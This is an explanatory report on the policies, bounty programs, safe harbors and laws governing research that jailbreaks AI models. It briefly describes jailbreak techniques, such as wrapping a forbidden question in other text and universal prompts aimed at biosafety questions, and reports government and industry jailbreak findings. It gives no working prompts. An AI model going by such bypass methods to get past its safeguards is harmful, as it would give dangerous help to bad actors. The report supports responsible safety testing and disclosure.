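# Frameworks for Responsible Jailbreak Research on AI Systems

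## What jailbreak research is and who sets rules for it

Developers of AI models train them to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a biological weapon, and add filters that catch some of what the training misses. Jailbreak research tests whether someone can get past these measures. It is done by the developers' own staff, government institutes, universities, non-profits and independent individuals. No single body sets the rules, so researchers have to assemble them from company policies, the terms of bounty platforms, contract and criminal law, and a growing number of non-binding proposals.

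### Basic terms

The developer is the company that makes and operates the model under test. A safeguard is any measure that stops the model from giving harmful help, such as a recipe for a nerve agent. Parsons (2026), in *Vulnerability disclosure for AI safeguards*, quotes a British government description of safeguards that includes both changes to the model itself, such as refusal training, and outside tools, such as classifiers. Classifiers are separate AI systems that screen the model's inputs and outputs.

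A jailbreak is an input or method that makes a model give answers its safeguards should block. In *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a US think tank, gives a simple example in which a model refuses a question about making a bomb, then answers the same question once the user surrounds it with other text.

Researchers call a jailbreak narrow if it works for one question or a handful, and universal if it works across a wide range of forbidden requests. In practice, "universal" tends to mean that the jailbreak works on a particular list of questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered its top reward for one prompt that got all five of its biosafety questions answered from a fresh chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) also uses a set of biological questions, shared only with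 accepted participants. A jailbreak could pass either test and still fail on every request about cyberattacks. CNAS treats universality as a matter of degree, ranging from a single prompt, to many prompts in one domain, to many prompts across several domains.

Red teaming means testing a system as an adversary would, to find flaws before real adversaries do. In computer security, a red team has the target's authorization. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses the term more loosely, for outsiders' tests of released models with or without the developer's explicit consent. Governments also red-team models. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and, according to CNAS, found a universal jailbreak within six hours. Three months earlier, red teamers had spent more than 1,700 hours testing a new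 set of Anthropic's defenses without finding a universal jailbreak. These results don't show a trend, because the systems and attackers were different, but they do show how much a judgment about safeguards depends on which ones are tested and who tests them.

A bug bounty is a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws within its published scope. Anthropic's, for instance, pays for universal jailbreaks that draw out detailed information on biological threats. Under vetted access, a developer checks applicants and then permits them to test a model or use a less restricted one. People accepted into Anthropic's bounty get free access to a version of its latest model with the live classifiers attached, which they may use only for authorized red teaming.

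Coordinated disclosure means first telling those who can fix a flaw, then publishing after an agreed or reasonable delay. When Anthropic finds flaws in other people's software, it notifies the maintainers, then aims to share details after 30 days for the most serious flaws and 45 days for the rest, or once a patch is out.

### Safety flaws and conventional security flaws

Jailbreaks expose safety flaws, which let a user with an ordinary account, without breaking into anything, prompt a model to produce content that its developer forbids. A conventional security flaw, in contrast, lets someone do things on a computer system without permission, such as reading another customer's data or running code on the company's server.

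Developers direct reports of jailbreaks and reports of security flaws to different places and attach different conditions to them. Anthropic limits its jailbreak bounty to its classifiers. Anyone who finds a misconfigured server or an SQL injection (database commands slipped into an input field) has to follow a separate policy, the *Responsible Disclosure Policy*. In its public bounty for security flaws, Anthropic says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose what they find, but participants in the jailbreak bounty sign a non-disclosure agreement that covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed.

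OpenAI (2026) has a Security Bug Bounty and, since March 2026, a Safety Bug Bounty for abuse and safety risks that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities. The Safety Bug Bounty excludes jailbreaks. It covers AI agents hijacked by an attacker's text, leaks of proprietary information, and evasion of account controls. OpenAI may also pay, case by case, for other flaws that lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. OpenAI's private Bio Bounty Program covers universal jailbreaks in biology.

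The vocabulary adds to the confusion. 0DIN, Mozilla's bounty program for flaws in many companies' models, lists both a "guardrail jailbreak" and an "interpreter jailbreak". The first is a jailbreak in the usual sense, but the second is an escape from the restricted environment in which a model runs code, which is a conventional flaw. Organizations also disagree on what counts as a flaw. 0DIN accepts the extraction of a model's hidden instructions as a low-severity bug, while Anthropic does not try to prevent it and publishes its own models' instructions.

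Google and some researchers disagree about whether jailbreaks can be fixed quickly enough for conventional disclosure, in which the finder reports a flaw, the vendor patches it and the finder then publishes. Google keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure program because it says fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, dispute this because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. (Both have an interest in the matter, since Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks himself.) Both sides may be partly right. A developer can often block a particular jailbreak, but a model learns when to refuse from examples, and CNAS argues that better data can never make it refuse in exactly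 the right cases. AISI found some form of bypass in every system it tested, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025). It is therefore reasonable to delay publishing a jailbreak until the developer has fixed that method, but not until nobody can jailbreak the model.

### Why a test is hard to tell from an attack

A usage policy is the developer's list of forbidden uses. Longpre and colleagues explain that a breach of the policy is also a breach of the terms of service, the developer's contract with the user, and that the developer can respond by closing the account or going to court. A request for instructions for a chemical weapon would typically breach such a policy no matter who makes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that probing for harmful outputs still violates developers' usage policies.

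Someone who gets a chat model to answer questions it should refuse about a dangerous pathogen is running a safety test if she means to report the weakness, and preparing to do harm if she means to use the answers. Even the safety test may breach a contract unless the developer agreed to it beforehand. The prompts could be identical in every case. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking to get help with weapons and attack planning.

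Good-faith research is testing that aims to improve safety or security and takes care to avoid harm. Longpre and colleagues quote a definition from the US Justice Department's 2022 policy on security research and extend it to any model behavior that a usage policy forbids. Whether testing meets the definition depends on the tester's purpose, precautions against harm, and use of the findings. HackerOne, a company that hosts bounty programs for other organizations, uses nearly the same wording and names extortion as an example of bad faith. A student who stops once she has proof of a jailbreak and reports it privately would clearly be acting in good faith. But until she reports it, a developer monitoring her account would see only prompts and answers, which don't show her purpose or whether she will report the jailbreak.

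Developers face the same difficulty in deciding which requests to allow. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful cybersecurity work often differ only in who is doing it and under what authorization. The company therefore chose to block penetration testing and similar requests on Claude Fable 5, the model it released in June 2026, until it can better limit them to known good actors. The block also applies to legitimate testers.

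A safe harbor is meant to give honest testers some certainty in advance. A legal safe harbor is an organization's promise not to take legal action against good-faith research that follows stated rules. HackerOne published one for AI testing in January 2026 that its customers can adopt. A technical safe harbor is a developer's promise not to suspend or restrict accounts used for such research. Longpre and colleagues proposed a version in 2024 under which developers would reinstate researchers whose accounts they had suspended by mistake.

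Sometimes the parties disagree about whether a finding is a serious jailbreak, or one at all. Days after Fable 5 came out, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. The Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic cut off all public access. According to CNAS, the administration described the event as a jailbreak from a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". Katie Moussouris, a security expert to whom Anthropic had shown the White House's report, told *The Atlantic* that the testers had asked for help in finding and patching bugs and that this was "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic later reported that less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and called the behavior a borderline case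 for its safeguards. The company had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but Moussouris, who said that Anthropic was not paying her, had reached a similar one. Anthropic restored access and, as Quartz (2026) reported, conceded that the industry has no consistent way of evaluating jailbreaks. It has since drafted a severity scale with several partners.

### Who writes the rules

Developers have the most direct power over researchers because they control the account and usually the model. Few have rules written for jailbreaks. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer any concrete way to report jailbreaks, while Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from whatever disclosure programs they have. Promises of legal protection can also be written without jailbreaks in mind. IBM's safe harbor (2025), for example, is worded for testing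 security flaws.

Bounty platforms write standard terms, but HackerOne's safe harbors bind only the organizations that adopt them. Its AI safe harbor covers only systems that the adopter owns or controls (HackerOne, 2026). Bugcrowd receives reports for OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, according to Infosecurity Magazine, but OpenAI sets the scope. Through 0DIN, Mozilla pays for flaws in other developers' models. 0DIN's terms are an agreement between the researcher and Mozilla, so acceptance by 0DIN does not mean that the model's developer has given permission.

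Academics and civil-society groups can't impose rules on anyone and have mostly written proposals. These include *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024), *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Stanford HAI, 2025), and the paper by Longpre and colleagues. Much the same people wrote all three, so they are one argument made to several audiences rather than independent agreement. Still, HackerOne lists the work of Klyman and colleagues among the recommendations behind its AI safe harbor. Conferences and professional bodies have more power, since they can reject a paper or discipline a member, but their rules cover the ethics of a study and don't give permission to test anyone's model.

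Governments have so far adapted their existing rules and guidance. The US Justice Department announced in 2022 that it would no longer seek charges over good-faith security research under the main US anti-hacking statute, and CyberScoop describes HackerOne's AI safe harbor as an attempt to get industry to offer something similar for research on AI flaws. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has long-standing guidance, the *Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit*, for organizations that want to receive reports of ordinary flaws. The NCSC and AISI then considered how well that approach suits safeguards in *From bugs to bypasses* (2025). Professional Security summarizes the outcome as suggested principles for programs that take reports of safeguard bypasses, with or without a bounty. The advice is for those who run the programs. The UK also has a code of practice on AI cyber security,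 which applies to developers, system operators and data custodians but not to outside researchers, according to the list in HackerOne's *The UK’s AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

| Kind | Organization and document | Date | Whom it binds | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Anthropic, Model Safety Bug Bounty Program | March 2026 | Participants it accepts | Universal jailbreaks, biological threats |
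| Developer | Anthropic, cyber jailbreak program for Fable 5 | Mid-2026 | Anyone who submits | Jailbreaks, cybersecurity |
| Developer | Anthropic, Responsible Disclosure Policy | February 2025 version | People who report flaws in its systems | Conventional flaws |
| Developer | OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | March 2026 | Participants | AI abuse and safety risks, jailbreaks excluded |
| Developer | OpenAI, Bio Bounty Program | 2026, ongoing | Participants it accepts | Universal jailbreaks, biological threats |
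| Developer | Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, disclosure programs as Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe them | August 2026 | People who report through them | Conventional flaws |
| Developer | IBM, Safe Harbor Policy | February 2025 | IBM, toward researchers who meet its conditions | Conventional flaws |
| Platform | HackerOne, Gold Standard Safe Harbor | 2022, updated 2026 | Organizations that adopt it | Conventional flaws |
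| Platform | HackerOne, Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor | January 2026 | Organizations that adopt it | AI testing, including safety bypasses |
| Platform | 0DIN, bug bounty terms | October 2026 version | Researchers who submit, and Mozilla | Jailbreaks and some conventional flaws |
| Academic | Longpre and colleagues, safe harbor proposal | March 2024 | Nobody | Jailbreaks and other safety flaws |
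| Academic | Stanford HAI, policy brief | February 2025 | Nobody | Jailbreaks and other safety flaws |
| Civil society | Klyman and colleagues, safe harbor proposal | June 2024 | Nobody | AI safety research |
| Civil society | CNAS, recommendations to the US government | June 2026 | Nobody | Jailbreaks |
| Government | US Justice Department, charging policy, as CyberScoop reports it | 2022 | Federal prosecutors | Conventional security research |
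| Government | NCSC, Vulnerability Disclosure Toolkit | Version 2 | Nobody (guidance) | Conventional flaws |
| Government | NCSC and AISI, From bugs to bypasses | September 2025 | Nobody (guidance) | Safeguard bypasses, including jailbreaks |

### One study, several sets of rules

No single code governs jailbreak research, and most of the binding rules are agreements about one company's systems. For example, a university team that wants to try one jailbreak on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is bound by three contracts from the start. If the team joins the Anthropic and OpenAI bounties, it also takes on two confidentiality agreements. Google has no jailbreak program to join. National law applies throughout, and a conference may later ask how the team did the work.

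These rules can conflict. Anthropic forbids participants to disclose a jailbreak outside its program without consent, so a team that found one there would need consent before reporting it to 0DIN. Barton-Cooper and Gleave add that the agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness, which is when a warning would help most.

A researcher first has to establish whether the developer permits the test, and in what words, and then whether the law allows it. A company can promise not to sue, but as Longpre and colleagues note, that promise gives no protection from criminal liability. Next the researcher chooses between working independently and applying to a bounty or vetted access program, and then plans the study so that it exposes nobody to harm, including the people who will read the outputs. The researcher then needs to report any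 finding to someone who can act on it. The last decision is what to publish and when. This order is only rough, because an early choice can settle a later one. For example, a researcher who signs Anthropic's non-disclosure agreement before testing has already given up the right to publish without the company's consent.

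## Getting the developer's permission to test

Developers rarely say in one place whether outsiders may try to jailbreak a model. OpenAI, for example, bans jailbreaking in its usage policy but promises researchers protection, or "safe harbor", in the rules of a bounty program. A researcher has to find both, then check what the safe harbor covers and who decides whether she acted in good faith.

### Reading a developer's terms

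The contract that applies depends on the account. OpenAI has one set of terms for individuals, another for businesses and users of its API (the interface through which software sends prompts to a model), and a third for individuals in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) prohibits individuals from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations" and from extracting output automatically. A researcher who uses a script to send hundreds of jailbreak prompts to ChatGPT from a personal account and save the answers could therefore break both rules. Moving the study to the API would not make the jailbreaking permissible, because OpenAI's 2025 services agreement for businesses and API users contains the same ban on bypassing safety mitigations.

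The contract also requires users to follow the usage policy. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that takes effect on November 20, 2026, forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards". It does not define "unsolicited". The word most naturally means testing that OpenAI did not ask for, so the ban on unsolicited testing would not cover participants in its bounties or the red teamers it commissions.

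OpenAI lets customers use its models for "research" and for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission appears in rules about training other models and does not lift the ban on safety testing. Elsewhere in its policies, OpenAI says it may grant specific partners exceptions case by case, after considering who they are, what they propose, and what safeguards and compliance commitments they offer. An exception may come with written terms and covers only the approved partner, use and conditions. OpenAI's only example is national security, intelligence and law enforcement work, so a university that applied to run a jailbreak study would be asking for a kind of exception the policy does not mention.

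Anthropic's exception for security research mostly concerns systems it doesn't own. The company exempts security testing from the cyber section of its usage policy if the tester owns or operates the system, has the owner's authorization, or works within an authorized bounty or disclosure program. A researcher could therefore ask Claude to help attack her own server. If Anthropic's live cyber safeguards interfere, she can apply for adjusted access through its Cyber Verification Program. She would still need Anthropic's authorization to jailbreak Claude, because Claude belongs to Anthropic. The exemption also applies only to the cyber section, so it would not cover test prompts about weapons, which Anthropic deals with separately.

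OpenAI's safe harbor is harder to interpret. As of November 2025, OpenAI's bounty rules put jailbreaks out of scope and offer no payment for them. On the same page, OpenAI promises safe harbor for "model issues research conducted in accordance with this policy" and says the policy overrides any conflicting agreement. A researcher could argue that this protects a jailbreak study despite the ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI could answer that a study of an out-of-scope issue does not follow the policy. It could also point to its Terms of Use, which supersede other agreements apart from service-specific terms. Because OpenAI gives both documents priority, a researcher can't tell from the wording which would prevail. According to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the newer Safety Bug Bounty follows the same rules with several additions, so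 the ambiguity probably carries over.

It is safer to ask the developer first. HackerOne advises researchers to do the same before any borderline conduct. On a help page, OpenAI refers researchers to its disclosure policy for how to request authorization, but its disclosure page refers them to the bounty program for detailed rules. A useful request would name the model, accounts, dates, kinds of prompts and plan for storing the outputs. It would also list the clauses the study would otherwise breach and ask the developer to waive them in writing.

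Researchers should not treat a lack of enforcement as permission. Longpre and colleagues observed in 2024 that OpenAI was often lax in enforcing its usage policy, but its current terms allow it to enforce provisions it has not enforced before. Saving a dated copy of the terms is also worthwhile, because OpenAI gives 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users, but other changes take effect as soon as it posts them.

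### How five developers' terms compare

Davidson, Burnat and colleagues (2026), in *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms*, compared the terms that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI had in force in November 2025. They started with a list of every clause in Anthropic's terms, which were the most detailed, and added any clauses that appeared only in the other companies' terms. They found that all five companies banned platform abuse, a category that often included breaching guardrails, and concluded that red teaming would be prohibited. They read the terms but did not interview researchers, so their study does not show how often developers apply these bans to honest testers.

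Only Anthropic and OpenAI had specific clauses on developing weapons. All five companies banned illegal activities, so a researcher still may not ask Google's or DeepSeek's model for a nerve agent recipe, but the limits are harder to find without a specific clause. Google's terms took the most work to piece together, because a Gemini user has to consider the Gemini API terms, Google's wider API terms and a general policy on prohibited uses of generative AI.

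Rules on other subjects can also restrict a jailbreak study. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, reports that Anthropic forbids customers from training other AI models on its models' outputs without prior authorization. A team that planned to use Claude's answers to train its own grading classifier would have to ask permission for that too.

| Developer | Document and date | Rule on jailbreak tests | Exception or safe harbor | Who judges good faith |
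|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Usage policies, effective November 20, 2026; bounty rules, November 2025 | Forbids "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards" | Case-by-case exceptions for approved partners; safe harbor for "model issues research" | OpenAI approves exceptions, and denies safe harbor for reports made with threats |
| Anthropic | Usage policy, latest version effective November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas; disclosure policy, March 2024 wording | Forbids platform abuse (November 2025) | Exempts authorized security testing from the cyber section | Anthropic, at its "final and sole discretion" (March 2024) |
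| Google | Generative AI policy, November 2025, as Davidson and colleagues describe it | Forbids platform abuse, in broad terms | Keeps jailbreaks out of its disclosure program (August 2026) | No rule reported |
| Meta | Terms and safe harbor, March 2024, as Longpre and colleagues describe them | Forbids jailbreaks | Safe harbor for conventional security flaws only | Meta, at its "final and sole discretion" |
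| DeepSeek (open-weight) | Terms of service, November 2025, as Davidson and colleagues describe them | Forbids platform abuse and compromising computer systems | None reported | No rule reported |

Meta's entry is more than two years old, so it is a better guide to which clauses to look for than to Meta's current terms.

DeepSeek is an open-weight developer, which means it publishes its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and anyone can run a copy on their own computers. Longpre and colleagues gave this as a reason Meta's Llama models were popular among red teamers, who could test them without risking an account. For a local copy, the main document to read is the license that comes with the weights, which can have unexpected conditions. Meta's license for Llama 2, for example, ended a user's access if the model's outputs became part of intellectual property litigation.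 A local test also leaves out any filters the developer runs around its hosted service, so permission to study the weights may not be enough to study the developer's full safeguards.

### The 2024 proposal for two safe harbors

Longpre and 22 co-authors published their proposal in March 2024, along with an open letter asking AI companies to adopt it. In informal conversations, colleagues who test models had told them that some delayed studies or chose less sensitive problems because they feared losing their accounts. Longpre et al. acknowledge that this sample was skewed because it left out anyone the risks had already deterred from testing.

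They proposed a legal safe harbor and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbor, a developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its disclosure policy, and would treat that research as authorized under US anti-hacking law. It would make no copyright claim over bypassed protections and would waive, for that research only, any of its terms that forbade it. If someone else sued the researcher, the developer would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

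Under the technical safe harbor, the developer would make all reasonable efforts not to penalize accounts used for good-faith research. It would offer an access program with independent and timely review of proposals, and a transparent appeals process for anyone whose account it restricted. It would also promise not to limit research just because the results might go against the company's interests.

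In return, researchers would test only systems within the developer's scope and promptly report what they found. They would keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or for longer if publication would break the law. They would avoid invading privacy, disrupting systems or destroying data. If they came across other people's data, they would stop testing, report it at once and delete their copies. These duties come from conventional security testing and fit jailbreaks imperfectly. For example, they cover how to handle other people's data but not how to handle working instructions for something dangerous that the model itself has produced.

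Protection would depend on how people behaved, and they would have to be able to justify their behavior afterwards, in court if necessary. They would not have to prove in advance that they were researchers. Research that was already illegal, or that ignored reasonable disclosure rules, would not qualify.

Judging conduct after the fact works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a court can review months of behavior, while a developer trying to stop misuse has to decide whether to suspend an account as the prompts arrive. "A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" therefore suggests that developers let universities, government bodies or nonprofits approve researchers beforehand. Each of these partners would provide access through its own API keys, so the developer could trace usage to it, and would be responsible for any misuse. Meta had already used the University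 of Michigan as an intermediary for research on its social media data.

"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" notes that companies might choose only a few partners or leave out their critics. It recommends that the National AI Research Resource, a US program through which AI developers already share resources with researchers, help select the partners. A developer that does not want to share control over access could instead publish its criteria and decisions on appeals, ideally with independent reviewers.

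Davidson and colleagues have since proposed a different solution, a standard "Research Use" addendum to developers' terms. It would expressly permit bona fide research, including research on sensitive topics, under appropriate ethical oversight, much as academic licenses do for proprietary software and datasets. Because the addendum would change the contract itself, researchers would not have to hope that a separate safe harbor overrides the usage policy. But the oversight requirement would suit universities better than independent researchers, many of whom have no ethics board.

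### What has changed since 2024

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere for then-current systems such as GPT-4 and Claude 2. Only Google and Inflection gave any justification to users they took action against. The researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Existing safe harbors generally covered conventional security flaws but not jailbreaks.

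A Knight First Amendment Institute post by eight of the proposal's authors, which launched the open letter, described two partial exceptions. Cohere allowed "intentional stress testing of the API and adversarial attacks" if the tester disclosed the results appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI had extended its safe harbor to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading an early draft of the proposal. This is the clearest sign that the proposal influenced a developer, although the scope remained ambiguous, according to the post.

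In February 2025, Stanford HAI assessed seven leading developers and found that none offered comprehensive protection for outside research. Developers have since added more ways to take part, such as Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties and Anthropic's published address for jailbreak reports. But the bounties admit only people the companies accept, and accepting reports from anyone does not necessarily authorize the tests behind them. OpenAI's usage policy also forbids unsolicited safety testing. Judging by the written terms, the considerable gains since 2024 have gone mostly to researchers whom developers select.

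### HackerOne's safe harbor for AI research

HackerOne's AI safe harbor (2026) covers attempts to bypass a model's safety measures, as well as tests of unintended outputs and robustness. This makes it much closer to what jailbreak researchers need than HackerOne's older Gold Standard Safe Harbor, which is for conventional security research.

A company that adopts the statement recognizes good-faith AI research as authorized activity and agrees not to take legal action over it. It also gives researchers a limited exemption from restrictive terms of service. Without this exemption, a researcher could have the company's authorization and still breach its contract, because jailbreak tests often violate usage policies.

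The adopting company also agrees to support researchers if a third party brings a claim over authorized research. The comparable promise in the proposal by Longpre and colleagues is to make the researcher's good faith known. Such a statement could be valuable evidence, but it is much less help than paying for a lawyer. Researchers should ask what kind of support a company would provide before relying on it.

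The safe harbor covers only the adopter's own systems, and it does not widen the scope of a bounty program. So a retailer could display the safe harbor badge on its program page while listing only its website as open to testing. Someone who wanted to jailbreak the retailer's chatbot would need to check the list of systems as well as the badge.

HackerOne switches on the older safe harbor by default for new programs, and customers who don't want it must contact HackerOne to opt out. To adopt the AI safe harbor, a customer must select "Yes", which HackerOne marks as the recommended choice. After that, only HackerOne staff can switch it off.

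HackerOne does not explain the difference. One likely reason is that the AI safe harbor is new and less familiar to customers. A company that opens a bounty program has normally decided to let people look for security flaws, but it may not have considered letting them draw out content that its own terms forbid. Some customers may also have no AI system to test. HackerOne does say that a consensus is emerging in favor of protecting good-faith AI research and that many programs already act in this spirit, which would be an argument for turning the AI safe harbor on by default. For now, a jailbreak researcher can learn very little from a company's presence on HackerOne. Anthropic, for instance, is a HackerOne customer, but that alone does not mean it has adopted the AI safe harbor.

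### Who decides what counts as good faith

Developers ban jailbreaking partly to deter people who want to do harm, and they worry that those people would exploit any exception for researchers. Someone caught collecting advice on weapons could claim to have been red teaming. Supporters of safe harbors reply that this claim would not protect people unless they could show that they had stayed within scope, reported the jailbreak promptly and kept the details confidential.

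The reply is convincing about lawsuits. A developer with a safe harbor could still sue a person who never reported anything, and the fear of being sued over terms of service seems unlikely to deter a terrorist. The reply is weaker about account suspensions. If a developer leaves an account open until it can judge the user's conduct, a malicious user gets more answers in the meantime. He might also report a minor jailbreak to look like a researcher and keep a better one for himself.

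Longpre and colleagues concede that the main difficulty with a technical safe harbor is telling researchers from malicious users, though they consider it tractable. Having universities vet applicants beforehand would deal with much of the problem, but it would also exclude some capable people who have no institution behind them. Longpre and colleagues weigh these drawbacks against the effect of the present rules, which discourage honest testers from studying weaknesses that malicious users are free to exploit.

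In March 2024, Meta and Anthropic each reserved "final and sole discretion" over whether a researcher was acting in good faith. A promise to protect researchers based on their conduct offers little security under this condition, because the company can escape it by deciding that the researcher acted in bad faith. The company also has a stake in that decision if the research is embarrassing. Longpre and colleagues call removing sole discretion the most important condition of a legal safe harbor.

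Developers and researchers can honestly disagree about what good faith requires. According to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*, Anthropic's disclosure policy for security flaws expects researchers to do only what is "minimally required to reasonably prove" that a vulnerability exists. One successful prompt may prove that a jailbreak exists, but a scientist might need several hundred to measure how often it works. If a developer applied the same standard to jailbreaks, it could treat every prompt after the first successful one as bad faith, while other scientists would see those prompts as ordinary method.

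A company can also write its own interests into the definition. The US Justice Department's definition requires researchers to avoid harm to individuals or the public, and IBM's version also requires them to avoid harm to IBM. This is reasonable if it means damage to IBM's systems, but it could also be read to include a paper that damages IBM's reputation.

HackerOne recommends that the organization and the researcher try to agree on whether a particular action was in good faith, rather than the organization deciding alone. If they can't agree, they should look to best practices and standards. HackerOne also says a safe harbor should cover good-faith research whether or not the researcher accepted the program's terms beforehand. An organization should not withdraw protection retroactively because of a later disagreement, although clear evidence of bad faith would mean the protection had never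 applied.

This arrangement is better for researchers than sole discretion, but HackerOne's guidance names no arbitrator, and the two sides may disagree about whether the evidence of bad faith is clear. Best practices are also less settled for jailbreaks than for conventional security testing. The developer holds the account logs and sometimes has to act within minutes, which is a good reason to let it suspend an account temporarily, but not to give it the final word on whether the researcher keeps her legal protection.

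### Testing a model inside another company's product

Suppose a researcher wants to try jailbreaking a travel company's booking assistant, which runs on an OpenAI model. The travel company wrote the assistant's instructions and added a filter. OpenAI trained the model and may apply further safeguards. She would be testing both companies' work, and neither company can waive the other's terms.

If the travel company has adopted HackerOne's AI safe harbor and lists the assistant as open to testing, the researcher has the company's authorization, an exemption from its terms, and its support if OpenAI objects. She does not have OpenAI's permission, because the travel company can authorize testing only on systems it owns or controls.

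OpenAI's own safe harbor is unlikely to cover another company's booking assistant, because OpenAI's bounty rules authorize testing of its in-scope systems. Similarly, under OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, researchers who test for risks from the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools and data, must comply with the terms of any third parties involved.

The researcher may never have signed a contract with OpenAI, but the travel company has. Her prompts would reach OpenAI through the travel company's account, and OpenAI forbids its business customers from bypassing safety mitigations. OpenAI might hold the travel company responsible and cut off the assistant for all its users. If the assistant ran on Claude instead, the researcher herself might be in breach of Anthropic's usage policy, which ConductAtlas describes as covering the end users of third-party products.

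If the researcher wants to study the model, she can ask OpenAI for permission to test it through her own account, without involving the travel company. If she wants to study the assistant as customers use it, she needs the travel company's written permission and OpenAI's agreement. The travel company is probably better placed to ask OpenAI because it is already a customer. OpenAI limits exceptions to the approved partner and use, so even if the travel company has an exception for its own tests, the researcher should make sure that it names her and her study. She could also ask for a test copy of the assistant on a separate account, to reduce the risk that a suspension affects real customers.

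The two companies may need to share her report, since the travel company can change its filter but only OpenAI can retrain the model. She should settle beforehand whether they may share her name too. GitHub, which hosts software code, promises in its bug bounty's safe harbor not to give third parties a researcher's identifying information without the researcher's written permission. Without a similar promise, the travel company might give OpenAI her name along with a report of testing that OpenAI never authorized.

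## Checking what the law allows

A developer that offers a safe harbor waives only its own civil claims. Prosecutors can still bring charges, and other people the test affects, such as the owner of a website that a jailbroken agent breaks into, can still sue. A safe harbor also doesn't override government orders, such as the one that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 in June 2026.

The developer's permission still matters in criminal law, because the main US and UK anti-hacking statutes punish unauthorized access and the owner's consent can make access authorized. If a developer writes "we authorize this testing", there may be no offence, but "we will not sue" leaves open whether the access was authorized. A researcher who negotiates an exception to a developer's terms should ask for both statements.

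### US anti-hacking law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it a crime to obtain information from a computer by accessing it without authorization or by exceeding authorized access. It also lets people sue over certain losses. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court considered a police officer who had looked up a license plate in a police database for money. The Court held that a person exceeds authorized access by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The officer had not done so, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was forbidden.

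An ordinary jailbreak is a poor fit for the Act on this reading. The researcher has an account, types text into the same interface as everyone else, and gets text back. The developer objects to what she asked for, which resembles the forbidden purpose in *Van Buren*. A prosecutor could reply that refusal training is a closed gate. That argument seems weak for a recipe the model composes on request, but stronger for the model's hidden instructions or another customer's data, which were already on the computer and being kept from her by the developer. The Court left open whether a gate must be technical or can be a contract term.

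Some conduct around a jailbreak is legally riskier than the jailbreak itself. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a federal appeals court found that a company had violated the CFAA by continuing to access Facebook after Facebook told it to stop. A researcher who opens a new account after a ban is in a similar position, particularly if the developer has told her in writing to stop. Breaking out of the restricted environment where a model runs code and using a jailbroken agent to enter someone else's computer are both much closer to ordinary hacking.

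### The Justice Department's charging policy

On May 19, 2022, the Department of Justice (2022) told federal prosecutors not to bring CFAA charges over good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test, investigate or correct "a security flaw or vulnerability" in good faith, take care to avoid harm, and use the results primarily to promote security or safety.

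A test can qualify without finding a security flaw, because the policy's definition depends on the purpose of the access. But that purpose must concern a security flaw, and many safety tests have a different purpose. For example, a team that checks whether a model writes racist rejection letters is not looking for a security flaw in any usual sense. The case is somewhat stronger for a jailbreak that gets a model to give instructions for making a pathogen, because it defeats a protective measure that a real adversary would also want to defeat. Even so, a prosecutor could point out that OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty treats AI safety risks as distinct from security vulnerabilities. The policy may therefore cover some jailbreak research, but it does not clearly cover safety testing in general.

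Some evidence suggests that the department is sympathetic. In April 2024, the head of its computer crime section wrote to the Copyright Office to stress the value of research into the trustworthiness and safety of AI systems. The letter did not change the definition, but his section's opinion carries weight because prosecutors must consult it before bringing any CFAA charge. They must also inform the Deputy Attorney General if they want to proceed against its advice, as Legal News (2022) reported.

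Another part of the policy is probably more useful to someone who jailbreaks a model from her own account. According to Jones Day's *Department of Justice Significantly Revises Policy on Charging CFAA Violations* (2022), the department will decline to prosecute most cases in which the accused only exceeded what a contract allowed. This protection doesn't depend on whether a jailbreak counts as a security flaw.

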